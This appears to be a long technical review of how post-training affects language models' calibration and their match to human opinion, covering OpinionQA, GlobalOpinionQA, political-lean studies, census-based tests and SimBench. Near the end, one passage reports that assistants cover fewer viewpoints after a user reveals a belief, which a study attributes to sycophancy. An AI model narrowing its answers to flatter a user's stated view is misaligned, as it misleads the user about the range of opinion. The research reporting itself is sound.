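Finlay and colleagues have the model state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, it estimates how often it would solve the problem, and training compares this estimate with the share of its sampled replies that were right. After answering, it estimates how likely that answer is to be right. On GPQA, the 7-billion-parameter model's second estimate had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.149 for RLCR.

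The stage reported for each training run was chosen by its calibration on the same mathematics questions that appear in the table, so those figures may be too favourable. The GPQA result does not have this problem. The results also show why ECE is not enough on its own. When the 30-billion-parameter model stated its confidence only before reasoning, its ECE was 0.023, nearly the best of all, but its AUROC was 0.508, so its confidence was almost useless for separating right answers from wrong ones.

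*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and uses the probability of the first relative to the second as the model's confidence, instead of having the model write a number. A written number varies from one sample to the next. If a model says 90% half the time and 50% the other half, its average Brier score is 0.04 worse than if it always said 70%. The relative probability doesn't have this variation, and training can adjust it directly, without the model first having to produce a better number. Fan and colleagues report higher accuracy and better calibration than the earlier methods they tested, in both mathematics and code.

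Puri and colleagues extend RLCR so that a model gives several answers, each with its own confidence. Where only one answer can be right, they require the confidences to add up to no more than 100%, which rules out the contradictory confidences that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. In a test of medical diagnosis, however, their model's first listed answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained to give one answer.

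### Comparison with the original base model

Ma, Wang, Finlay and their colleagues all call their starting models "base", but these models had already had some post-training. Damani and colleagues started from a true base model, and RLCR reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.03.

Base models are weak at stating their confidence, though. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a base model is well calibrated when its confidence is measured by how often its direct answers agree. Damani and colleagues did not compare the stated confidence of their calibration-trained model with that measure of the base model's confidence. They calculated answer probabilities only for the RLVR model, whose ECE by that measure was 0.36. Their experiment therefore shows that a calibration reward can teach a model to state its confidence well, but not whether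 that stated confidence is better calibrated than the base model's own probabilities.

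## OpinionQA: whose opinions models give before and after human feedback

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compares base and post-trained models' answers to opinion questions with people's answers. Its dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls. Pew recorded respondents' demographics and party affiliation, so the researchers could compare each model with the US public as a whole and with 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

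The study covered nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, and five had further training meant to align them with human preferences. The companies only partly described their models, so a base model and a post-trained model from the same company may differ in more than post-training.

### One survey question through the method

One question about guns offers four answers, from "A great deal" to "Not at all", and a fifth option for refusing to answer. The model receives the question with the options lettered A to E, and the researchers record the probability it gives each letter as the next token. Suppose the model gives 45% to A, 27% to B, 9% each to C and D, 5% to E and the remaining 5% to other tokens. The researchers keep only the four answers and rescale their probabilities to add up to 100%, which gives 50% for A, 30% for B and 10% each for C and D. They compare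 refusals separately.

Suppose the respondents split 30/30/20/20. Turning the model's distribution into theirs means moving 0.1 two steps, from A to C, and 0.1 three steps, from A to D, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5. The longest possible move is three steps, and the model's score on this question is

1 − 0.5 ÷ 3 = 0.833

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a model's overall score is its average over all questions. A model that put all its probability on "A great deal" would score 0.567 on this question. One that split it evenly among the options would score 0.933, which gives some support to a later objection that base models look representative only because they answer almost uniformly.

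### Which groups the models matched best

All 60 groups gave answers closer to the US public's than any model did. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. The table gives the scores by political ideology for two OpenAI models and two AI21 models.

| Respondents | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | j1-grande (base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (post-trained) |
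|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

The base models gave opinions closest to those of moderates, people on lower incomes, Protestants and Roman Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the base models resemble each other because they learned from similar snapshots of the internet. OpenAI's post-trained models came closer to the opinions of people who were liberal, well educated and well off. The score for the base model davinci falls from 0.801 for people earning under $30,000 to 0.777 for those earning $100,000 or more, while the score for the post-trained text-davinci-003 rises from 0.692 to 0.708.

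These differences between groups are small, and text-davinci-003 matches every ideological group, including liberals, less well than davinci does. Its score fell by 0.053 with liberals and by 0.111 with the very conservative. This relative shift towards liberals did not appear in all of OpenAI's post-trained models. The smallest, text-ada-001, scored highest with conservatives, at 0.707.

AI21's post-trained model is a clearer exception. Like the base models, it came closest to the opinions of moderates and people on low incomes. Its score was 0.027 lower than j1-grande's for the very conservative and almost the same for liberals, so any tilt in the same direction is slight. The comparison may understate the effect of post-training, because j1-grande might already have had some instruction tuning.

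The group a model matches best also varies by subject. Even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion. On average across traits such as income and ideology, the group it matched best overall was also its best match on 57.5% of topics.

The groups that OpenAI's models favour resemble the InstructGPT contractors described by Ouyang and colleagues, who were mostly young, White or Southeast Asian, and college-educated. But OpenAI has not published who rated outputs for its commercial models, so Santurkar and colleagues decline to conclude that the raters' own opinions caused the shift. Very few of the InstructGPT contractors were 65 or older, and the models match that age group poorly. The shortage of older contractors can't be the whole explanation, because the base models, whose outputs no contractor had rated, also match older people poorly.

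### The most common view instead of the spread of views

The scores also fell because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, such as approval of Joe Biden. Even people in the same political group disagree more than this.

For example, suppose liberals split 60/25/10/5 across a question's four answers. A model that splits 99/1/0/0 almost always gives their most common answer but scores only 0.80. A model that splits 40/30/20/10 is less liberal but scores 0.87, because its answers are spread more like theirs.

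Santurkar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison after sharpening each group's answers by lowering the temperature. At a temperature of 0.25, for example, the liberals' 60% becomes 97%, and the 99/1/0/0 model now scores 0.99. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to these sharpened views of liberals and moderates. A test that looked only at each group's most common answer would have rated the model highly representative of Democrats, although the model misses most of the disagreement among them.

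Telling the model which group to represent helped only a little. The researchers tried three kinds of prompt for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions and kept the best result for each question. Most models then matched the group somewhat better but still matched some groups better than others.

Raising the temperature might also help, since it fixed much of the miscalibration that Anthropic found after RLHF. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, sampled ten answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo on whether messages were offensive or abusive, and compared them with the votes of human annotators. Raising the temperature from almost 0 to 2 reduced the TVD from 0.26 to 0.22 on one dataset and from 0.13 to 0.12 on another. On the third, where annotators were unanimous on 86% of the messages, the TVD rose from 0.08 to 0.10. The gains are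 small, and each test used only 101 messages. Temperature cannot change which answer is most common, so raising it could restore some of the spread but not remove a political lean.

### Global opinion and personality questions

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, repeated the comparison with open models and other countries. They used 741 questions from the international surveys collected in GlobalOpinionQA, and a personality inventory in which people rate how well each of 120 statements, such as "Make friends easily", describes them. Every prompt included solved examples so that base models would answer with a letter, and the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over five prompts.

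They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two distributions with their average and is zero when the two are identical. The table gives the distance between the models' answers and those of American respondents on GlobalOpinionQA, before and after post-training. It also gives the entropy of the models' answers, which is not normalized here. The entropy of the Americans' answers was 0.99.

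| Base → post-trained model | Distance | Distance after shuffling | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Alpaca | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.45 → 0.50 | 1.38 → 1.15 |
| LLaMA → Tulu | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.62 | 1.38 → 0.67 |
| Llama 2 7B → Chat | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.66 | 1.20 → 0.61 |
| Llama 2 13B → Chat | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.67 | 1.19 → 0.51 |
| Gemma 7B → IT | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.61 | 1.40 → 0.81 |
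| davinci-002 → GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.59 | 1.24 → 0.76 |

Post-training increased the distance in every pair. Alpaca and Tulu had only instruction tuning, so RLHF is not necessary for the effect. The base models did not match people's disagreement well either. Their answers were spread more evenly than the Americans' answers, while the answers of every post-trained model except Alpaca were spread less evenly.

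For the third column, Sorensen and colleagues randomly reassigned each model's probabilities among the options. This leaves the entropy unchanged but removes any information about which options people prefer. The distance rose for all the models, so their answers contain some of this information. They conclude that entropy explains part of the similarity to people but perhaps not all of it.

In the table, shuffling raised the distance at least as much for each post-trained model as for its base version, so the gap between the two did not shrink. The base models' advantage on these questions therefore seems to come mainly from spreading their answers more widely, not from predicting better which answers are popular.

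There is little sign that post-training shifted the models towards any one country. It moved Llama 2 13B away from Japanese, American and German respondents by 0.15, 0.16 and 0.16 respectively, and Gemma by 0.18, 0.16 and 0.16. On the personality inventory, the base model was closer to people in every pair except OpenAI's, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44 after post-training. The researchers advise caution about that pair because OpenAI has not confirmed that davinci-002 is the base of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

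### Political lean in newer pairs of models

Two later studies looked at political lean in matched pairs of open models, with both versions in a pair sharing the same pretraining. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) had models respond to 89 political statements, mostly in free text. They took the statements from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey, and the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz that they consider unscientific. They wrote three versions of each statement, one with the opposite political meaning, and combined these with ten ways of asking. A classifier labelled each response as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral.

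They subtract the share of responses that disagree from the share that agree, separately for left-wing and right-wing statements. The model's lean is the right-wing figure minus the left-wing figure, divided by two. A model with 0.5 on left-wing statements and −0.3 on right-wing ones has a lean of (−0.3 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = −0.4, on a scale where −1 is furthest left.

In all three open families (Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral), the post-trained models were clearly to the left of their base versions, which scored around zero. A model that agreed with every statement or answered at random would score zero, so that score does not prove a model is balanced. The base models' scores were also very uncertain and depended on the wording of the prompt. Llama 2 7B leaned moderately left when asked for its opinion and strongly right when asked to "please respond".

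*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) raises this problem as a general objection. Base models often write incoherent text or ignore the instructions, which pulls their measured lean towards zero. Post-training could then reveal an existing lean instead of creating one.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, partly answer the objection. They asked base and post-trained versions of three models whether they supported or opposed policies from a large US election survey, and placed the answers on the same scale as the human respondents. They ran each version five times with the options in each order and kept the most common answer. They dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose whichever option came first. The other base versions gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the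 time, so they weren't answering at random.

On the 2022 survey, the post-trained versions all scored about −2.75, close to the average of −3.06 for people who call themselves strong Democrats. Post-training moved Qwen 2.5 7B left by 3.4 points, Falcon 3 by 2.9 and Llama 3.1 70B by 1.0. On the 2024 survey, the shifts were 3.0, 2.4 and 1.6. The post-trained versions were also more consistent than the base models. They mixed liberal and conservative answers about as much as strong partisans do, while the base models were at least as inconsistent as the median voter.

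Swapping the order of the options rules out a preference for the first option, but not a preference for the word "Support". A base model that supported most proposals regardless of their content would give the same answers in both orders and still score near the centre. The base models' central position is therefore less certain than the left lean of the post-trained versions.

*The Hidden Bias* (2025) offers a rival explanation for that lean. It found that all the models it tested leaned left, and attributes this to their shared training data. Similar post-training could also produce a shared lean. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can separate the two causes, provided the base model is measured well. Both may contribute. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B already scored −1.73 on the 2022 survey, between weak and strong Democrats.

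The lean persists in more recent assistants. All 41 models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested on the 2022 survey, including some from 2026, fell on the Democratic side. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also found that larger instruction-tuned models mostly lean left and libertarian, but warns against concluding that every model has a stable ideology.

### Should a model match a population?

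Santurkar and her co-authors call OpinionQA a probe rather than a benchmark to optimize, because they do not treat a perfect match with human opinion as the goal. A model that matched exactly would also reproduce the public's racist views, and no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion at once.

Sorensen and colleagues argue that developers should often try to represent more views, and describe three ways to do so. A survey by Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change.

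- Overton pluralism means setting out all three positions in one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable.
- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a requested point of view, such as one that puts people with limited mobility first.
- Distributional pluralism means giving the three positions in 50%, 30% and 20% of answers. Distributional fidelity measures this.

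A researcher who wants to simulate a survey needs the third kind, distributional pluralism, but it would work badly for someone asking an assistant about car-free streets. One user in five would read only the case for no change, with no sign that most residents disagree, and another user would get a different answer to the same question. An assistant could therefore serve its users better by setting out all the positions, even though it would lose distributional pluralism.

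Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. It can also create a false balance when an answer gives a fringe view as much space as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has. To do this, a model would need an accurate estimate of the distribution of opinion, even though it no longer samples from it.

A model can also match the whole population while being wrong about the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, one of two equal-sized groups chooses option A 80% of the time and the other 20%, and a model reverses the two figures. The model's overall distribution matches the population's exactly, with a TVD of 0, but its distribution for each group has a TVD of 0.6 from that group's actual answers.

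### One answer that gathers several

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested whether post-training replaces varied answers with a single answer that covers the same content. They sampled five answers per question from Llama 2 7B and its chat version. The set included 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics, such as whether some widely reported gap is a myth. GPT-4 classified each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

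The base model mostly answered yes or no, and its samples often disagreed with each other. The chat model answered "both" much more often and was more consistent. For 50 open-ended questions, GPT-4 judged how much of each base answer the chat answer covered. The base answers with the most content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful, so the researchers conclude that post-training mainly filtered out poor material and combined the rest.

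The chat model had much more room to do this because its answers to the disputed questions were about eleven times as long as the base model's. One chat answer was more than twice as long as five base answers together. The study also compares the chat model with the base model, not with people. If the base model never mentions a view, the chat model can omit it too without losing any coverage. Lake and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They tested no model above 7 billion parameters.

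They also found that the base model could imitate the chat model without further training. When the prompt included examples of the chat model's answers and a summary of the desired answer, the closest of five base model answers was almost as similar to a chat answer as chat answers were to each other. The summary contains much of the answer's content, so this doesn't show that the base model would produce such answers unaided.

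### How much of the range assistants cover

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, consider yes-or-no questions unrealistic and measured coverage by surveying people instead. They recruited 1,208 Americans, chosen to resemble the US population, and asked each person three of 60 questions. Participants wrote their own view, rated how well eight assistants' answers represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers grouped participants who voted similarly and treated each group as sharing a viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating of the answer is at least 4 out of 5.

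For a question about gun control, this produced six viewpoints. An answer that covered only two of them, the call for stricter laws (held by 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by 5%), would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it, and would give the same answer 0.66.

The eight assistants scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on the unweighted version. Covering one viewpoint per question would score 0.169, so the assistants present more than one side but leave out most viewpoints. Combining the best answers from all eight raised coverage to only 0.687. On the weighted version, every model except DeepSeek V3 scored below 0.524, the score for covering only the largest viewpoint on each question. This could mean that assistants often fail to represent the majority, or that large groups contain more varied people, whose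 average rating is less likely to reach 4.

These results weaken the argument that one balanced answer makes up for the lost spread. They do not show that post-training narrowed the range, because all eight models were post-trained and nobody rated base models.

Covering many viewpoints is also different from seeming neutral, since a bland centrist answer may offend nobody while leaving out most views. Across seven of the models, those that covered more viewpoints tended to look more politically slanted to raters in an earlier study. The correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41, but with so few models this could easily be chance.

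An assistant may also be able to argue for a view that it does not mention unprompted. *POW* (2025) mapped the political positions that assistants would argue for. Most would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for right-wing economics combined with social liberalism, but would argue for positions further left and more liberal than their default. The range of positions widened from Meta's Llama 2 to Llama 4. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Llama 4 covered fewer viewpoints in its ordinary answers than Llama 3.3, so a model can become easier to steer without presenting more views by default.

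Coverage can shrink further during a conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks real online discussions into separate claims and checks how many of them an assistant's answer includes. Assistants included fewer after the user revealed a belief, which the study attributes to sycophancy.

There is still little evidence of this kind. Wu and Bodhwani identified 29 studies that state both which kind of pluralism they test and whose opinions they compare models with. Only four test Overton pluralism, and none of them tests it separately by country or demographic group.

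## The American Community Survey: do base models only look representative?

On OpinionQA, base models matched the US public better than most post-trained models. They could have done so without any information about public opinion by splitting their answers evenly among the options, because an even split is never very far from a group's answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) examined this possibility in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, using the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year.

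The researchers compared models' answers to 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 survey, about topics such as sex, health insurance and income, with the answers of about 3.2 million people. The 43 models included base models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 and post-trained models such as GPT-4. As in OpinionQA, the researchers measured the models' answers by the probabilities they assigned to the option letters.

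People split almost evenly between male and female when asked their sex, while nearly everyone answers "No" when asked about giving birth in the past 12 months. Yet each base model's answers had similar normalized entropy on every question, and this entropy tended to rise with the size of the model. The researchers therefore suspected that the answers depended on something other than the content of the questions.

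### A preference for the letter A

To test this, they presented each question with its options in every possible order, while the letters stayed in alphabetical order. (They capped the number of orders at 5,000 for questions with many options and at 50 for OpenAI's models.) If only the content of the options mattered, each letter would receive the same average probability. They therefore define

A-bias = average probability of "A" − 1 ÷ number of options

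Suppose a model assigns "male" a probability of 85% when it is option A and 25% when it is option B. In the second case "female" is option A and gets 75%, so option A averages 80% and the A-bias is 0.3. The model's corrected answer for "male" is the average over the two orders, (85 + 25) ÷ 2 = 55%.

All the models had a substantial bias toward option A. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, some of which chose A almost regardless of the question. It was about as strong in post-trained models as in base models. In a separate test of base models, an option's letter usually affected the choice more than its position did. When the researchers relabelled option B as "I", small models preferred "I", perhaps because "I" begins even more English sentences than "A" does. Labels such as R, S and N weakened the bias toward particular letters but strengthened the bias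 toward particular positions.

People also tend to favour options near the top of a written list. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, reversed the options in 271 survey questions and made four other kinds of change that shift people's answers, such as wording that invites agreement. None of their nine models shifted in the human direction on all five, and all reacted to misspellings that don't affect people. Llama 2's chat versions generally reacted less than the base versions to the changes that affect people, and more to the misspellings. Models' order effects therefore don't match human ones well, which is a good reason to correct for them.

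### Nearly even answers after the correction

After the correction, the base models' normalized entropy was close to 1 on every question, whatever their size. For comparison, a yes-or-no question to which 95% of people answer "No" has a normalized entropy of 0.29. Post-trained models' entropy varied much more from question to question, but their answers were generally still spread more evenly than people's.

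Measured by KL divergence, every model's answers were closer on average to an even split than to the answers of the US population or of any state. Post-training clearly reduced the distance from the census only in the largest models. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Prompt wording probably doesn't explain this. Open models gave similar results when the prompt included the survey's name or an instruction to answer as if they lived in a US household.

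Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also had models fill in whole questionnaires, with their earlier answers in the prompt. A classifier could tell these questionnaires from real ones with more than 90% accuracy for every model. With equal numbers of each, that accuracy implies a TVD of at least 0.8 between the two sets.

The models may still contain information about the population, for two reasons. First, averaging over orders can make an answer more even. Suppose a model favours "No" by 4 to 1 based on a question's content, but being option A multiplies an option's odds by 20. "No" then gets 98.8% as option A (80 to 1) and 16.7% as option B (4 to 20). The average is 58%, although the content alone would give 80%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds would recover the 80%. In the extreme case, a model that always picks A has a perfectly even corrected answer, whatever information it contains.

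Second, a model can be closer to an even split than to people and still predict people's answers better than an even split does. If 90% of people answer "No" and a model gives "No" 65%, the TVD is 0.15 between the model and an even split, 0.25 between the model and people, and 0.40 between an even split and people. So GPT-4's result on the other 19 questions doesn't show that an even split would have matched the census better.

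### How an even split can beat a better-informed model

An even split can still score better than a model that correctly identifies the most common answer. For example, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, used GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset they assembled, to test an Anthropic model after RLHF. When they asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of only 1.35%. The table assumes that everyone who did not choose the economy chose democracy.

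| Country | People choosing the economy | TVD from Anthropic's model | TVD from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Turkey | 48.7% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Russia | 83.1% | 0.82 | 0.33 |

Although Anthropic's model favours the more common answer in the United States and Turkey, the even split is closer to people's answers in all three countries. The even split appears to represent Turkey best, but only because Turkish respondents were almost evenly divided.

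### What remains of the OpinionQA results

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran open models on the OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA surveys. The more evenly a group answered, the better most models seemed to represent it. In the OpinionQA surveys, the groups that base models had matched best (people on low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics) gave the most even answers in their respective categories. People aged 65 and over and widowed people, whom the models had matched poorly, gave the least even answers.

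This largely undermines the idea that base models matched certain groups because those groups wrote more of the training text, since almost any model that spreads its answers evenly across the options would produce the same ranking of groups.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups after RLHF could also be an artefact, but their evidence for this is weaker. Because of the cost, they left OpenAI's models, where the shift was clearest, out of the new runs. Three large post-trained Llama models did not fit the pattern before the correction for order. Text-davinci-003 put nearly all its probability on one option rather than spreading it evenly.

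Santurkar and colleagues had already checked the effect of order by shuffling the options of each question once and using the same shuffle for every model. One shuffle doesn't remove A-bias from a single question, but across 1,498 questions a preference for A is unlikely to consistently favour one political group. The table gives each model's score for liberals minus its score for conservatives, so a positive number means the model was closer to liberals.

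| Model | Original order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | +0.001 | −0.009 |
| text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | +0.038 | +0.047 |
| j1-grande (base) | −0.014 | −0.010 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (post-trained) | +0.008 | −0.017 |

text-davinci-003's tilt towards liberals grew slightly when the options were in random order, so the order of the options did not cause it. AI21's post-trained model had a much smaller tilt, which reversed when the order was random. Santurkar and colleagues write that each model still tended to match largely the same groups, which is true of OpenAI's model but not of AI21's.

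Some of the remaining tilt could come from text-davinci-003's certainty. If two groups favour the same option, a model that puts nearly all its probability on that option will be closer to the group that agrees more. With shuffled options, both base models in the table were slightly closer to conservatives. If base models spread their probability almost evenly across the options, this suggests that conservatives' answers were a little more evenly spread than liberals', which would make a very certain model look more liberal than it is.

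Later studies of matched open models found a shift to the left without measuring it by distance from a group. This problem therefore weakens the evidence that post-trained models lean left much less than the evidence that base models resemble particular groups.

### Do base models' answers contain any information?

When Sorensen and colleagues randomly reassigned base models' probabilities among the answer options on GlobalOpinionQA, every base model's answers moved further from people's. This would have changed nothing if the models had given every option the same probability. The prompts included solved examples, which may have helped the base models use the content of the questions.

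However, they averaged over prompts with different example answers, not over option orders. If people often choose the first option, a model biased toward A will match them by accident, and reassigning its probabilities will remove that match. The results also depended on the questions. On the personality inventory, reassignment made no difference for the base version of Llama 2 13B and reduced the distance between davinci-002 and people from 0.60 to 0.55.

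Scoring models against an even split, as SIMBENCH does, answers the objection directly. *Beyond Averages* (2026) sets a harder test for simulated shoppers. One of its baselines is people's overall distribution of answers, which stays the same whatever condition the question describes. No model beat this baseline at predicting how much people would buy, even though the models had information about the condition. The best models did beat all the baselines at predicting which brand people would choose.

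Researchers can also read the model's written answer instead of relying on option letters. In instruction-tuned models, the most probable first letter can differ from the answer the model then writes. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-letter probabilities badly misrepresented the written answers and were more biased towards particular options. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers also changed less than first-letter answers when researchers altered the questions. The exception was a Mistral model, whose first letters usually matched its written answers and were about as stable.

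Some of the order bias in post-trained models therefore comes from how researchers read the models' answers. These two studies covered only instruction-tuned models, so they do not show whether base models would give less evenly spread answers in free text. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) also found that the match to individual respondents varied strongly with how the model produced its answer. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models came much closer to the spread of human answers when asked for a whole distribution than when asked for a single answer.

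### Census data as a test of calibration

Census data can also test calibration on outcomes that the available information doesn't determine. People with the same age, education and occupation can have different incomes, so a calibrated model has to spread its probability over a range of incomes, however much it has learned about such people in general. A quiz question has one right answer, so a model that has learned the answer can give it a probability of 1 and still be calibrated.

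Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, built a test of this kind. They gave 17 models ten facts about each of 160,000 census respondents and asked whether the person's income was above or below $50,000. They stated in the prompt that the person had taken part in a 2018 survey of US residents, because a model's probabilities generally cannot be calibrated for several populations at once. They averaged over both orders of the answer options and gave no solved examples.

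ECE here measures the gap between the predicted probability of a high income and the share of people who have one, and AUROC measures how well the probabilities separate high from low earners. The table gives results before and after post-training for six of the eight pairs.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 → 0.27 | 0.20 → 0.27 | 0.86 → 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 → 0.21 | 0.19 → 0.22 | 0.85 → 0.85 |
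| Yi 34B | 0.25 → 0.19 | 0.22 → 0.19 | 0.85 → 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 → 0.16 | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.83 → 0.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 → 0.32 | 0.26 → 0.30 | 0.81 → 0.85 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24 → 0.61 | 0.27 → 0.59 | 0.76 → 0.84 |

Post-training increased ECE in six of the eight pairs, but the base models were badly calibrated too. By comparison, a logistic regression fitted to 1.5 million other respondents had an ECE of 0.03. The base models' probabilities clustered around 50%, while the post-trained models' were often near 0% or 100%. On average, Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 percentage points before post-training and overconfident by 22 points after.

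A model that always predicted 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25. The post-trained Llama 3 70B scored worse, at 0.27, although it ranked people by income well and classified 69% of them correctly. Its extreme probabilities worsened its score more than its ability to distinguish higher earners from lower earners improved it.

The base version of Llama 3 70B ranked people equally well, and better than the logistic regression, whose AUROC was 0.79. Its answers were close to 50%, but the small differences between them were very informative. This is further reason not to treat nearly even answers to the census questions as proof of ignorance.

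A base model can also look well calibrated just because its answers are nearly even. On a second task, predicting whether a person had a job, Gemma 2B Base had an ECE of only 0.01, but its Brier score was 0.24, hardly better than always answering 50%, and its AUROC was 0.63. Its ECE was probably low because roughly half the people in the data were employed; on the income task, it was 0.14. Post-training increased ECE on the employment task in five of the eight pairs and reduced it in three, so it tends to harm calibration, but with many exceptions.

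Cruz and colleagues also varied the number of facts Mixtral 8x7B received about each person, from two to all ten. With only place of birth and race, both the base and post-trained versions became less confident, as they should. But at every level of evidence, the post-trained version's probabilities were much more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.41, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version.

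Asking for a probability between 0 and 1 lowered ECE on the income task in eight of nine post-trained models. GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.24 to 0.05. AUROC usually fell slightly, probably because the models used only a few different numbers and so gave many people the same score. Among the base models, ECE fell in five and rose in three. The post-trained models therefore had usable information about uncertainty that the probabilities they assigned to the answer letters did not reflect.

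Base models' good calibration on quiz questions did not carry over to this task. One likely reason is that descriptions of census respondents followed by a lettered income question are rare in the training text. Solved examples might have helped, as they did in Anthropic's quiz tests.

Calibration can also differ between groups. At the same true probability of a high income, the post-trained Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores 0.17 lower on average than it gave Asian people. Some base models had the opposite bias and overestimated the incomes of Black people relative to other groups.

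Researchers still use relative answer probabilities as risk scores. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) does this for hospital patients' risk of death, but warns that rescaling the probabilities of the two answer words does not make the score a calibrated risk.

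## SimBench: 13 model pairs on questions where people agree and disagree

On the census questions, models' answers were rarely closer to people's answers than to an even split. SimBench applies the same comparison to a much wider range of questions, with a score of 0 for an even split and 100 for a perfect match. Hu and colleagues released it in October 2025 and tested 45 models on it, including 13 base models and their post-trained versions.

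SimBench's 20 datasets include opinion surveys from several continents, personality tests, choices between gambles, dilemmas about self-driving cars, ratings of jokes and general-knowledge questions. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 cases, each covering everyone who answered a question. The other part draws on five large surveys and has 6,343 cases, each covering a single group, such as people aged 30 to 49.

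Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had an average TVD of 0.191 from people, compared with 0.348 for the even split. These averages would give a score of 100 × (1 − 0.191 ÷ 0.348), or about 45. The official score is 40.8 because Hu and colleagues divide within each dataset before averaging, so an error counts for more in datasets where the even split is close to people's answers.

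Even a perfect model could not reach 100 on some datasets. In one, where people judge whether a number fits a pattern, only about ten people answered each question. If half the population would say "yes", the share who say "yes" in a sample of ten will differ from the true share by 12 percentage points on average.

### Post-trained models scored highest

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score, and DeepSeek-R1 was the best open model with 34.5. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. Ten of the 45 models scored below zero. These results don't isolate the effect of post-training, because Anthropic has not released Claude's base model. The table gives scores for eight of the 13 matched pairs.

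| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.5 | 18.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.8 | −12.0 |

The score rose in seven pairs and fell in the other six, which included all five pairs of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The average across the 13 pairs rose only from 8.1 to 9.6.

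### The gain shrinks as people disagree more

Hu and colleagues then grouped the questions by the normalized entropy of people's answers and calculated how much post-training changed the score in each group. Where people largely agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain fell to zero at an entropy of about 0.8, and above that post-training lowered the score. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the mode-seeking objectives of post-training.

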